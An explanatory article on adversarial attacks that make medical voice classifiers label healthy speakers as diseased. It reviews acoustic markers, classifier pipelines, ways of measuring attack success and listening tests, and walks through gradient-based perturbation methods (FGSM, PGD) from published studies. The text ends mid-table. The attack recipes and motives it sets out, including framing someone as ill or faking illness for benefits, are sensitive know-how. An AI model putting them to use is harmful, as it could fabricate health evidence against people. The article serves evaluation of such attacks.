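# Altering voice recordings to make medical classifiers report a disease that is not there

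## How a voice recording becomes a diagnosis, and why someone might falsify it

A voice classifier is a program that takes a voice recording and outputs a score or label for a medical condition. Researchers have built classifiers for Parkinson's disease, growths on the vocal folds, depression, COVID-19 and many other conditions, so far mostly as experiments. Much of the appeal is practical. Malo, Bouhouita-Guermech and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using voice and speech data in healthcare*, their review of the ethical and legal questions, that recording a voice is quick, cheap and painless, and that a patient can do it from home. But the classifier receives only a sound file, which people can edit. When someone alters a healthy speaker's recording and the classifier then labels the speaker as diseased, the result is an induced false positive.

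### What disease does to a voice

The lungs push air against the closed vocal folds, two bands of tissue in the larynx. The pressure parts them, some air escapes, and elastic recoil together with a drop in pressure draws them shut again. This cycle repeats a hundred times a second or more and produces a buzz, which the throat, tongue and lips then shape into vowels and consonants. Four measures of that buzz turn up constantly in the literature:

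- Pitch, in these studies, means the fundamental frequency: the number of vibration cycles per second, in hertz.
- Jitter is the average difference in length between one cycle and the next, as a share of the average cycle. At 100 hertz a cycle lasts 10 milliseconds, so neighbouring cycles that differ by 0.1 milliseconds give a jitter of 1%.
- Shimmer is the same thing for the strength (amplitude) of the cycles.
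- The harmonics-to-noise ratio compares the energy in the regular, repeating part of the sound with the energy in the rest, in decibels. At 20 decibels the regular part has a hundred times the energy of the noise.

Diseases of the vocal folds themselves are the simplest case. A nodule, for example, is a small benign growth on a fold. *The order in speech disorder* (Moëll, Sand Aronsson and colleagues, 2025) attributes the hoarse voice of people with nodules to irregular vibration. This irregularity should raise jitter and shimmer. Folds that fail to close fully also let air rush through, and the turbulence makes the voice breathy, which should lower the harmonics-to-noise ratio.

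Parkinson's disease affects the voice through the muscles. Moëll and colleagues describe the typical speech as monotonous and soft, sometimes slow and sometimes rapid and stuttering. Consonants blur because the tongue and lips stop short of their targets. *The Human Voice as a Digital Health Solution Leveraging Artificial Intelligence* (Muddaloor, Baraskar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the buzz of the voice has a lower pitch, a lower harmonics-to-noise ratio, and higher jitter and shimmer. It also describes an experiment by Suppa and colleagues in which 32% of early-stage patients had no overt voice impairment, but the classifier still detected one. If this holds up, it is good news for early diagnosis, but it also means that a doctor who listens to a recording, genuine or altered, may be unable to check the label by ear.

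*Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health* (Uy, Shaaban and Arnaout, 2026) reviewed 68 studies, 56 of them on depression, and found that depressed speakers generally talk more slowly, pause longer or more often, and have a lower or flatter pitch. Results for jitter and shimmer varied more. I would not rely heavily on any one of these patterns.

Only 2 of the 68 studies tested their findings on an independent or second dataset. Results also depend heavily on what speakers are asked to do. In one study that Uy and colleagues cite, people's descriptions of a picture predicted how lonely they were, but their free storytelling did not.

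The speaking task also limits what a classifier can detect. Many researchers ask people to hold a vowel, usually "ah", because accent and language affect it less than they affect ordinary speech. A held vowel has no pauses or consonants, so it works well for detecting diseases of the vocal folds but leaves out most of what depression changes in speech.

Jitter or pause length should count as a sign of disease only after validation, but researchers have used the word "biomarker" loosely. *Recommendations for Successful Implementation of the Use of Vocal Biomarkers*, a 2022 paper from a Luxembourg group, defined a vocal biomarker as a feature, or combination of features, of the voice signal associated with a clinical outcome, and called for validation. In 2026 a panel of 24 experts from Europe and North America published consensus definitions under the name VOCAL. *Predicting disease through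 voice recordings and AI* (2026), a press release from the Luxembourg Institute of Health, one of the two institutions that led the work, explains that the definitions were needed because people were using "voice", "speech" and "vocal" biomarker interchangeably for different things.

The panel's main step was to distinguish vocal measures from vocal biomarkers. As Neuroscience News' *Teaching AI to “Listen” for Disease* paraphrases the definitions, a vocal measure is any quantity that can be computed from a voice or speech recording, such as jitter or pause length. A vocal biomarker is a measure or set of measures that has been formally clinically validated as a reliable indicator of a disease, a biological process or a physiological state. Below that general concept the panel arranged four levels: heart and breathing sounds, voice, speech and articulation, and language and cognition. By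 the panel's definition, most of the candidates in Uy and colleagues' review would presumably still be only vocal measures.

The review *Master protocols in vocal biomarker development to reduce variability* recommends validating vocal biomarkers in three stages, using the Digital Medicine Society's V3 framework. Verification tests whether the microphone captures the sound faithfully, analytical validation tests whether the software computes the measure correctly, and clinical validation tests whether the measure tracks the condition in patients. All three stages test measurement, so a biomarker could pass them and still be easy to falsify.

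### From sound file to label

In *Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning-Based Voice Disorder Detection Systems* (2024), Perelli, Panzino and colleagues at the University of Cagliari built six voice classifiers for disorders such as polyps, cysts and paralysis of the vocal folds, and then attacked them. This section uses their pipeline as its example. If a healthy person holds an "ah" for two seconds, recording it at 25,000 measurements per second produces a list of 50,000 numbers.

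The program first cuts the list into snippets, short slices that it classifies separately. Some of the Cagliari classifiers use 200-millisecond snippets that overlap by 160 milliseconds, so a new one starts every 40 milliseconds and the two seconds yield 46 snippets. The others use one-second snippets that overlap by 900 milliseconds, which yields 11. Slicing gives the classifier inputs of a fixed size and produces more training examples, which are scarce in this field. The extra examples help less than the same number of separate recordings would, because neighbouring snippets contain mostly the same sound.

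Next, the program converts each snippet into a form that brings out its frequencies. One common form is the mel-spectrogram, a picture with time along one axis, frequency along the other, and brightness for energy. Its frequency axis follows the mel scale, which roughly imitates human hearing. A common formula for it is

m = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f/700)

where f is the frequency in hertz. Between 100 and 200 hertz the scale rises by about 133 mels, and between 5,000 and 5,100 hertz by only about 20, so low frequencies get far more of the picture.

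Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, or MFCCs, compress this further. The program takes the logarithm of the energy E in each of K mel bands and computes

cₙ = Σₖ log(Eₖ) · cos(πn(k − ½)/K)

for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, often keeping only the first dozen or so values. The low coefficients describe the broad shape of the spectrum and the higher ones its fine detail. They work well as input, but no single coefficient corresponds to anything a clinician could hear. Uy and colleagues found no consistent direction of change across the coefficients in depression, although 37 of their 68 studies used them.

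A third option is to use a representation learned by another network, such as wav2vec 2.0, which researchers at Facebook published in 2020. They trained it on large amounts of unlabeled speech by hiding stretches of the audio and having the network pick out what belonged in the gaps, a form of self-supervised learning. The network turns each 20 milliseconds or so of sound into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, which a smaller classifier trained on patients' recordings can take as input. Perelli and colleagues used only mel-spectrograms and MFCCs.

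The classifier then gives each snippet a score, for example between 0 for healthy and 1 for diseased. Some of the Cagliari classifiers use MobileNetV3Small, a compact network first trained on ordinary photographs. The group could retrain it on voices because a spectrogram is also a picture.

The last step is to combine the snippets' scores into one label. Perelli and colleagues label each snippet and take a majority vote, so a recording is labeled diseased only if at least 24 of the 46 short snippets are. Other designs average the scores and compare the average with a threshold. The two rules can disagree. If three snippets score 0.55, 0.55 and 0.1 and the threshold is 0.5, the vote gives "diseased" and the average, 0.4, gives "healthy". An attacker has to push many snippets slightly over the threshold to change a vote, but a few extreme scores may be enough to change the result of an average.

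### Ordinary errors and induced ones

Every classifier makes mistakes, even on unaltered recordings. Its sensitivity is the share of diseased speakers it labels diseased, and its specificity is the share of healthy speakers it labels healthy. A false positive is a healthy speaker labeled diseased, so the false-positive rate is one minus the specificity. Lowering the threshold detects more disease but also produces more false positives.

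Accuracy, the figure that papers most often highlight, can hide low specificity. Moëll and colleagues list 92% accuracy for a Parkinson's classifier by Lahmiri and colleagues, on a dataset of 147 Parkinson's entries and 48 healthy ones. A program that labeled every entry Parkinson's would reach 75% accuracy on the same data, with a specificity of zero.

False positives are an even bigger problem when a disease is rare. In a hypothetical screening programme, 10 of 1,000 participants have the disease, and the classifier has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It correctly identifies 9 of the 10 patients, but also labels 99 of the 990 healthy people as diseased. Even without any tampering, more than nine in ten positive results are wrong.

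An induced false positive differs from these 99 because someone caused it by altering a healthy speaker's recording that the classifier would otherwise have labelled correctly. This is why Perelli and colleagues attacked only healthy recordings that their classifiers had already labelled correctly, and why the attack success rate, the standard measure, excludes recordings that were misclassified before the attack. Nobody can distinguish the two kinds of error by the label alone. The acoustic change may even be the same, since Perelli and colleagues note that shifts in tone and pitch like those they introduced also occur without an attack.

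The opposite manipulation makes a sick patient's recording pass as healthy. Perelli and colleagues mention both directions but tested only faking a disease. Their results may not apply to hiding one, because if a classifier already tends to label recordings "diseased", a false "diseased" result is easier to produce than a false "healthy" one.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model err. In the classic form, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ such that the classifier labels the original recording x "healthy" and the altered recording x + δ "diseased". The attacker keeps δ below some limit so that listeners notice little or nothing. Some falsifications do not fit this formula. Voice conversion, for example, rebuilds the whole sound of the recording while keeping the words.

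What an attacker can do depends on what he knows. In a white-box attack, he knows the classifier's structure and parameters and can calculate which small changes will move the score most. In a black-box attack, he works without this knowledge and can at most observe the classifier's outputs. Some attackers fall in between. Perelli and colleagues distinguish a black-box attacker who alters the whole file from one who has learned that the program cuts it into snippets and can therefore alter them individually. An outsider would normally lack white-box access to a product on a company's server, but anyone has it for a research model whose code and parameters are public.

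### Why anyone would do it

Either the speaker or someone else may alter a recording. Perelli and colleagues mostly consider attackers who want to harm the speaker. An attacker could fabricate evidence that the speaker is ill, and the speaker could then lose a job opportunity or pay more for health insurance. If the speaker is a public figure, their reputation could suffer. Harassers could also circulate the recording. Perelli and colleagues compare this with deepfakes, which can do damage before any expert has examined them.

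Malo and colleagues list discrimination and misuse of data among the social risks of health voice data in general. Those risks exist even when every recording is genuine, but falsification could also create damaging health information about someone who has no illness.

To frame someone as ill, an attacker needs a suitable recording of them. An interview or a voice message might be enough for a depression classifier that works on ordinary speech. A classifier that requires a sustained "ah" is harder to use this way, because few people leave such recordings where others can find them.

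A speaker might also want the label for himself, to support a claim for sick pay, a disability benefit or an insurance payout. People sometimes feign illness in front of doctors, and the same incentives could lead them to try it with software. Muddaloor and colleagues list conscious vocalizing by patients and unsupervised recording among the limitations of studies in this area, so it is plausible that speakers can influence the result. A speaker faking his own illness has an advantage over someone falsifying a stranger's recording, because he can make as many recordings as he likes and submit the one that works.

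Third, someone could sabotage a screening programme by sending in many altered recordings. In the invented programme above, doctors already have to examine 108 people with positive results. Adding 200 successful fakes would nearly triple that number, and real patients would wait longer.

So far, these motives are all hypothetical. Perelli and colleagues offer their scenarios as reasons to test the classifiers. In 2024 they knew of no earlier report of adversarial attacks on voice disorder classifiers, even in research. The scenarios also depend on employers, insurers or benefit offices acting on a classifier's output, but Muddaloor and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the American nor the European medicines regulator had approved any vocal biomarker.

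The harm a false label could do would depend on how doctors followed it up. They diagnose vocal fold disorders by interview, listening and laryngoscopy, a direct look at the folds, so they should catch a false report of a polyp at the first appointment. Parkinson's disease is harder to rule out because the standard way to diagnose it is from history and symptoms, and early symptoms can be slight. A false label of depression would probably be the worst for the victim, because clinicians diagnose depression from interviews and questionnaires, and someone who says he feels fine has no scan or blood test to prove it.

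## How the success of an attack is measured

Suppose a voice classifier labels 80 of 100 healthy speakers correctly. An attacker alters the recordings of those 80, and the classifier now labels 60 of them diseased. Researchers could report this as an attack success rate of 75% or a false-positive rate of 80%. If they also tested 100 patients, they could report that accuracy fell by 30 percentage points. All three figures would be correct, but they measure different things, and none measures whether a listener would notice the alteration.

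### Counting the errors

The attack success rate is a simple fraction:

attack success rate = correct labels that the attack flipped / correct labels before the attack = 60/80 = 75%

The attack success rate measures how likely an attacker is to succeed against a healthy person whom the software would otherwise have cleared. *SoundBreak* (Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that answer questions about videos, uses the same formula.

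Some papers divide by a different number. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025), a paper on software that recognises radio transmitters by their signals, divides the number of wrong labels after the attack by the total number of test signals. By that formula the invented attack scores 80%, and doing nothing would score 20%, because the 20 speakers the classifier had mislabelled before the attack count as successes.

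The false-positive rate under attack covers every healthy speaker:

false-positive rate under attack = healthy speakers labelled diseased after the attack / all healthy speakers = (20 + 60)/100 = 80%

This assumes that the attack does not accidentally correct any of the 20 earlier mistakes. The false-positive rate matters most to whoever runs a screening programme. It also depends on how good the classifier was to begin with:

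new rate = old rate + attack success rate × (1 − old rate)

In the example, the false-positive rate after the attack is 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.80. The same attack success rate of 75% would raise a false-positive rate of 4% to 76%, and a false-positive rate of 60% to 90%. The increase is smaller for the worse classifier because it labelled fewer healthy speakers correctly before the attack, which left fewer correct labels to change.

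Eighty recordings are also a small sample. A common way to express the uncertainty is the 95% Wilson interval, a range of underlying success rates that fit the observed one. For an observed share p among n recordings, with z = 1.96, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

If an attack succeeds for 60 of 80 speakers, its success rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval (Wilson method) of about 65% to 83%. For 6 of 8 speakers the rate is the same, but the interval is 41% to 93%. The interval accounts only for chance in which speakers were sampled. A different microphone or language could change the success rate further.

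Researchers should also state how many attempts they allowed, because the success rate per speaker can be much higher than the rate per altered recording. If an attacker can submit three altered versions of a recording, and each has an independent 30% chance of working, at least one works 1 − 0.7³ = 66% of the time. Attempts on the same voice probably succeed or fail together to some extent, so the true figure would be lower.

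### What pooled accuracy hides

Accuracy under attack mixes the two groups:

accuracy under attack = (healthy speakers labelled healthy + patients labelled diseased) / all speakers

Suppose that the classifier labels 85 of the 100 patients correctly and that nobody alters their recordings.

| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, labelled healthy | 80 | 20 |
| Healthy, labelled diseased | 20 | 80 |
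| Patients, labelled diseased | 85 | 85 |
| Patients, labelled healthy | 15 | 15 |
| Accuracy | 82.5% | 52.5% |

Under the attack, the classifier labels 80% of healthy people as diseased, yet its accuracy is 52.5%, about what guessing would give. Accuracy stays that high because the attack doesn't alter the patients' recordings, most of which the classifier still labels correctly. In a population where 1% are ill, the same attack would cut accuracy from 80% to 21%.

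Accuracy also doesn't show whether an attack made healthy speakers look ill or patients look healthy. Another attacker might leave the healthy speakers alone and make 60 of the 85 correctly labelled patients pass as healthy, and accuracy would again be 52.5%. If the two groups are the same size, accuracy can be 52.5% with anywhere from 5% to 100% of the healthy speakers labelled correctly.

*Adversarial Robustness Analysis in Automatic Pathological Speech Detection Approaches* (Amiri and Kodrasi, 2024) describes attacks on Parkinson's classifiers using small perturbations and reports accuracy pooled over 50 patients and 50 healthy speakers. Pooled accuracy must be very low to show that an attack made most healthy speakers appear ill, because errors on patients also lower it. At an accuracy of 2%, for example, the classifier must have mislabeled at least 96% of the healthy speakers, even if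 it mislabeled every patient too.

Averaging the attack success rates of the two groups hides the difference between them. In the invented example, the rate is 75% for healthy speakers and zero for patients, so the average is 37.5%, which is far from the rate for either group. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on radar image recognition, averages the rates of all classes in this way.

### Why flipping a snippet is not flipping a person

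An attack can succeed on a large share of snippets without changing a single diagnosis. Suppose ten healthy speakers have 46 snippets each, all labelled healthy before the attack. Under the Cagliari group's majority vote, a speaker is classified as diseased if at least 24 of those snippets are labelled "diseased". An attack that flips 22 snippets per speaker succeeds on 48% of snippets but changes no diagnosis. Flipping 24 per speaker raises the snippet success rate only to 52%, but gives all ten people a false diagnosis.

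How the flips are distributed across speakers also matters. If an attacker flipped every snippet from five of ten speakers and none from the others, the success rate would be 50% whether counted by snippet or by speaker.

Amiri and Kodrasi avoid this problem by calculating accuracy per speaker. Each speaker read ten sentences and a short text, about 55 seconds of speech. To label the speaker, Amiri and Kodrasi averaged the classifier's probabilities over the whole recording. An attacker who altered one sentence might change the classifier's label for that sentence without changing its label for the speaker.

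Counting snippets instead of speakers makes a study look larger than it is. Ten speakers yield 460 snippets. If those snippets were independent, a 50% success rate would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 45% to 55%, but overlapping snippets of one voice are far from independent. When speakers are counted instead, success on five out of ten has an interval of 24% to 76%.

### Measuring the size of the change

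A loud enough noise will probably disrupt any classifier, so a success rate means little without some measure of how much the recording changed. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) treats attack success and the audibility of the perturbation as two separate axes. The commonest measure for the second is the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the original recording x with the perturbation δ:

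signal-to-noise ratio = 20 · log₁₀(√Σxₙ² / √Σδₙ²)

The sums run over all the numbers in the sound file, and the result is in decibels. At 60 decibels, the original has a million times the energy of the perturbation. Some papers invert the fraction. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018), an early study of attacks on speech recognition, measured the perturbation relative to the recording, so quieter perturbations have more negative values.

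Researchers decide what counts as a small perturbation. Hussain and colleagues describe attacks as low in distortion if a variant of the signal-to-noise ratio stays above 0 decibels and the spectrogram changes little. At 0 decibels, the perturbation has as much energy as the original sound.

The signal-to-noise ratio is an average over the whole recording, so it can miss brief sounds that a listener would notice. If an attacker concentrates all of the perturbation's energy in 1% of the recording, the perturbation is 20 decibels stronger there than the overall figure suggests and may sound like a click. The ratio also ignores masking, in which a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) used masking to hide perturbations that were not especially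 quiet.

The signal-to-noise ratio is close to useless for voice conversion. Delaying a pure 100-hertz tone by 5 milliseconds, half a cycle, doesn't change how it sounds, but it puts every peak where a trough was. The difference between the two waveforms then has twice the amplitude of the tone, which gives a ratio of −6 decibels. Voice conversion constantly changes the timing of a waveform, so a low ratio doesn't indicate how the result sounds.

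Researchers therefore add measures from telephony and speech enhancement, most of which compare the altered recording with the original. Amiri and Kodrasi used several, including these three:

- STOI (short-time objective intelligibility) compares how the energy in each frequency band rises and falls over short stretches of time. A value of 1 means no difference. It was designed to predict how many words listeners understand, and a hiss can be plainly audible without obscuring any words. On a held "ah" there are no words to understand.
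- PESQ (perceptual evaluation of speech quality) imitates some properties of hearing and predicts how listeners would rate the sound. In their software, identical recordings score 4.6. PESQ ignores everything above 8,000 hertz, even if the classifier uses it.
- Cepstral distance compares the broad shape of the two spectra, using coefficients related to the MFCCs. Identical recordings have a distance of 0 decibels. It responds weakly to a change of pitch, because pitch belongs to the fine detail of the spectrum.

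The measures can give conflicting results for the same audio. *TransferBreaker* (2026) tested about four hours of attacked Polish speech at a signal-to-noise ratio of 27 decibels, so the perturbation had about 1/500 of the energy of the speech. STOI was 0.97, close to perfect, but PESQ was only 3.0. The study attributes most of the loss in PESQ to a faint hiss in the pauses between words, which would not have been apparent from STOI alone.

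When the attacker is imitating disease, a low score on a measure such as STOI could mean either that the attack damaged the recording or that the imitation succeeded. *Improving severity preservation of healthy-to-pathological voice conversion with global style tokens* (2023) used a measure related to STOI to compare the speech of Dutch speakers who had undergone surgery for tongue tumours with that of healthy speakers. The scores correlated at 0.82 with the severity that speech-language pathologists had heard, so a fake that imitates this kind of speech well should score lower.

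Computed measures also do not reliably match listeners' judgments. *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025) collected human ratings of 18,000 pairs of original and perturbed music clips, compared existing measures against them, and concluded that the field needed a better one. Using a neural network instead of a formula adds another risk, because the network can itself be attacked. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022) found that small perturbations shifted the scores of a network that rates speech quality without access to the original recording.

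### What listening tests can settle

The direct approach is to ask people, but their answers depend on what they are asked. Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online and gave each one of three tasks, all using the same kind of masked perturbation.

In the first task, people heard one recording and said whether it contained background noise. They reported noise in 23% of the altered recordings and 19% of the originals, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the second, they heard both versions and picked the more natural one. They chose the original 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In the third, they said whether two recordings were identical. They judged 76% of the altered pairs to be identical, compared with 85% of the pairs that were identical.

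The perturbation is inaudible by the first test, but some people can sometimes hear it in the other two. The first test is the most realistic for a faked illness, because a doctor or an insurer would not normally have the original recording for comparison.

Listening tests also need unaltered recordings because, as the 19% and 85% show, people sometimes hear noise in clean audio and differences between identical files. These baselines can vary between tests. When Qin and colleagues repeated the first task with a more audible kind of attack, people reported noise in only 6% of the clean recordings, probably because they had obviously noisy ones for comparison.

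*On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) points out that researchers running online listening tests cannot check participants' hearing or equipment, and that supporting a claim of inaudibility requires a soundproof room and controlled headphones. The study instead tested for plausibility, a weaker standard that allows a recording to sound altered as long as it does not sound suspicious.

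These measures do not show that a clinician would be deceived. For a tiny perturbation, a good quality score suggests the opposite. If the altered recording sounds just like the original, a clinician who listens to it hears a healthy voice and has reason to doubt the classifier. To deceive the clinician as well, the attacker has to change the recording audibly so that the voice sounds ill.

Tayebi Arasteh, Afza and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual implications of automatic anonymization in pathological speech*, come closest to separating the two questions, although they were disguising speakers' identities rather than faking disease. They altered the resonances in recordings of 180 German speakers, 120 of them patients, and played each original together with its altered version to ten listeners. The listeners identified the altered version 91% of the time, and experts did no better than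 laypeople. Average quality ratings fell from 79 to 49 out of 100.

A phoniatrician, a doctor who specialises in voice and speech, then graded the severity of the disorder in every recording without knowing which were altered. For three of the four patient groups, her grades for the original and altered versions agreed almost perfectly. So a recording can sound processed to listeners and still give the same clinical impression. Only one doctor graded the recordings, and the method was not meant to change the impression of illness, but the result is still a good reason not to infer a clinical verdict from a quality rating.

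A proper test of deception would give clinicians single recordings, in random order, of real patients, healthy speakers, and healthy speakers whose recordings had been altered. They would judge whether each speaker was ill and, separately, whether the recording was genuine. The questions should be separate because a clumsy fake might make the speaker sound more ill only because it sounds unnatural. *Improving severity preservation of healthy-to-pathological voice conversion with global style tokens* cites evidence that listeners often confuse severity with unnaturalness.

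### The controls a sound study needs

The simplest control is unaltered audio that has been saved, resampled and cut in the same way as the altered audio. If researchers store only the altered recordings in a compressed format, the compression may be causing the change in the classifier's output.

Comparing an attack with random noise of equal size shows whether it does anything that ordinary noise would not. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (2019) made this comparison and found that, at one setting, the designed perturbation succeeded 65% of the time, while random noise with the same peak did substantially worse. But equal peaks do not guarantee equal energy. Noise spread evenly between −ε and ε has an average energy of ε²/3, while a perturbation that is always at either limit has ε², three times as much. Matching the energy, and ideally the frequencies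 as well, is safer.

Attacks that use voice conversion need a separate control for the vocoder, which rebuilds the waveform from a computed description. The vocoder may leave traces, such as a slight buzz, that a classifier mistakes for hoarseness. Researchers should therefore pass the healthy recordings through the vocoder without adding any disease style. If this alone flips 20 of the 80 correct labels in the example, the vocoder accounts for 25 of the 75 percentage points in the attack's success rate, and the disease style adds the other 50. Without this control, researchers would attribute all 75 points to a convincing imitation of disease.

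The area under the curve does not measure how many healthy speakers a classifier reports as ill. *Addressing challenges in speaker anonymization to maintain utility while ensuring privacy* found that disguising voices lowered the area under the curve for detecting disorders only from 97.05% to 96.07%. This figure is the chance that a random patient gets a higher score than a random healthy speaker. If processing raised everyone's score by the same amount, the figure would not change, but many healthy speakers could cross the threshold for being reported as ill.

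The researchers must also keep each speaker's recordings entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data, as Amiri and Kodrasi did. Otherwise the classifier can learn to recognise individuals, which inflates its accuracy before the attack. The attacker should likewise choose his settings using speakers who are not in the test data. If he tries 20 settings on the test speakers and reports the best one, part of his success is luck.

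Finally, the attack needs to be tested on a classifier it was not tuned on. A white-box result fairly measures the worst case, but a perturbation may exploit quirks of a single network. Hussain and colleagues got success rates of up to 96% on the model they optimised against, but their perturbations transferred to other models only to a limited extent. If an attack flipped 60 of 80 labels on one voice classifier and 8 of 80 on another, the attacker would have found a weakness in the first classifier rather than a general way to make a healthy voice pass as diseased.

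## Perturbations too small to hear

An attacker can often change a classifier's label by adding a faint perturbation calculated for that classifier, whereas random noise of the same strength rarely changes it. Amiri and Kodrasi added calculated perturbations to speech at about a thousandth of its amplitude, and two Parkinson's classifiers then did worse than guessing.

### How an attacker calculates the perturbation

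When researchers train a classifier, they use a loss function to measure how wrong its output is. If the classifier gives a probability p that the speaker is ill, the usual loss for a healthy speaker is −log(1 − p), with the natural logarithm. At p = 0.1 the loss is 0.11, and at p = 0.9 it is 2.3. Training changes the classifier's parameters θ to make the loss small. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the recording to make the loss large:

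maximise L(f(x + δ; θ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the recording, y its correct label, f the classifier, δ the perturbation and ε the size limit. In the attacks below, no single number in the sound file may change by more than ε.

Even half a second of sound at 16,000 measurements per second contains 8,000 numbers, so the attacker cannot try every possible perturbation. Instead, he computes the gradient ∇ₓL, which gives the slope for each number, meaning how fast the loss rises or falls as that number increases. Backpropagation, the procedure researchers use to train neural networks, computes all 8,000 slopes in one pass. It requires the classifier's parameters, which is why these are white-box attacks.

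Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The attacker computes the gradient once and ignores how steep the slopes are. He adds ε to every number with a positive slope and subtracts ε from every number with a negative slope.

According to Goodfellow and colleagues, this crude step works because many tiny changes add up. Suppose a very simple classifier multiplies each of the 8,000 numbers by a weight of either 0.5 or −0.5, adds up the results, and labels the speaker diseased if the total is above zero. A healthy speaker scores −2. If the attacker moves each number by 0.001 in the direction of its weight, each change adds only 0.0005, but together they add 4, and the score becomes +2. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, typically moving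 the total by about 0.0005 × √8000, or 0.045.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that many neural networks respond almost linearly to small changes in their input. In one of their tests on handwritten digits, their method of altering images raised a network's error rate to 89.4%, although the changes were large enough to see.

Because a network is not exactly linear, the slopes at the original recording may be wrong a little further away. Projected gradient descent deals with this by taking small steps and computing the slopes again after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

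xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))]

where α is the step size and Π stands for cutting the change back to the limit. The procedure is:

1. Start from the original recording, or from a random point within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient for the current version.
3. Move every number by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a number is now more than ε away from its original value, move it back to the limit.
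5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps.

With ε = 0.001 and α = 0.0002, a number can reach its limit in five steps, or reverse direction if its slope changes sign before then.

To check whether the result depends on the starting point, Mądry and colleagues ran the method from 100,000 random points around each of several images. They got nearly the same final loss every time and concluded that other methods using only gradients would probably not find much better perturbations. Taking more steps still makes the attack somewhat stronger. An image classifier that they had trained to resist attacks was 56.1% accurate against the one-step method, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty.

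### Aiming only from healthy to diseased

Both formulas make the correct label less likely, whatever replaces it. An attacker who wants a specific label t can instead lower the loss for that label. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the one-step version:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, t))

If the classifier has only two labels, raising the loss for "healthy" and lowering the loss for "diseased" produce the same perturbation of a healthy speaker's recording. The loss for "healthy" is −log(1 − p) and the loss for "diseased" is −log p, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to "diseased", so both methods raise p.

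An attack meant to cause false positives differs from the general attack in whose recordings the attacker alters. He needs to alter only those of healthy speakers, whereas running the general attack on everyone also pushes patients towards "healthy". With more than two labels, the two formulas can give different perturbations, because the first makes "healthy" less likely, which could lead to any of several diseases, while the second aims at one of them.

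### The attack on two Parkinson's classifiers

Amiri and Kodrasi took 50 patients and 50 healthy speakers from PC-GITA, a collection of Spanish recordings. They attacked two classifiers with quite different designs.

One classifier is a convolutional neural network (CNN), which looks for local patterns in a picture. It works on half-second segments, with a new one starting every quarter of a second. The program turns each segment into a spectrogram, takes the logarithm of the magnitudes, and passes the result through two convolutional layers and a final layer that gives the probabilities. The other classifier runs wav2vec 2.0, a large network, on whole utterances. Amiri and Kodrasi left that network unchanged, averaged its embeddings over each utterance, and trained only a small two-layer network on the averages.

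They tested both by ten-fold cross-validation. In each round they trained on 80% of the data, used 10% to tune the training and tested on the remaining 10%, always with different speakers. They repeated the training with five random starting points. On unaltered recordings, the CNN labelled 76.6% of speakers correctly and the wav2vec2-based classifier 82.6%, with standard deviations of about 3 percentage points between training runs.

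Then they attacked the test recordings with ten steps of projected gradient descent, starting from the original audio. Following *On Adversarial Robustness of Audio Classifiers* (Lu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), they used the signal-to-noise ratio to limit the perturbation, with limits from 0 to 100 decibels in steps of 10.

When the ratio of speech to perturbation is 60 decibels, the speech has 1,000 times the amplitude of the perturbation, since 20 · log₁₀(1000) = 60. The ratio is always at least 60 decibels if no number in the recording changes by more than a thousandth of the recording's root-mean-square amplitude, a kind of average strength.

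An ordinary 16-bit sound file stores each number as one of 65,536 levels. If the speech has a root-mean-square amplitude of a twentieth of the maximum, a perturbation a thousandth as large is about 1.6 levels, so the attacker changes each number by roughly one or two of the smallest steps the file can record. At 80 decibels below the speech, the change would be about a sixth of a level, and rounding would remove it when someone saved the file.

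At 60 decibels, both classifiers were less than 50% accurate, which is worse than guessing, though the wav2vec2-based one was more robust overall. The computed quality measures were about as good as for identical recordings, so Amiri and Kodrasi describe the perturbations as imperceptible. A perturbation that only hid the signs of disease would lower accuracy to about 50%, so the further drop shows that this one pushed many speakers towards the wrong label.

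### How many healthy speakers received a false diagnosis

Amiri and Kodrasi do not report errors on healthy speakers separately, so readers have to infer the false-positive rate under attack for the Parkinson's classifiers. *Fooling End-to-end Speaker Verification by Adversarial Examples* (2018), a study of software that checks a speaker's identity, reports its false-positive rate under attack in a separate table.

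Because the two groups are the same size, accuracy is the average of H, the share of healthy speakers labelled correctly, and P, the share of patients labelled correctly:

accuracy = (H + P)/2, and therefore H ≤ 2 × accuracy

The second part follows because P cannot be negative. At an accuracy of 45%, H could still be as high as 90%, so we can infer very little about induced false positives from "below chance" alone. Amiri and Kodrasi show the exact accuracies for this part of the experiment only in a chart.

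Another part of the study gives a much tighter bound. For each of six kinds of background noise, Amiri and Kodrasi retrained the CNN on speech mixed with that noise, then tested it on speech with the same kind of noise, before and after adding a perturbation at the 60-decibel limit. They do not report the values in the last column of the table, which are inferred from their pooled figures.

| Background noise | Accuracy before the attack | Accuracy under attack | Healthy speakers labelled diseased under attack, at least |
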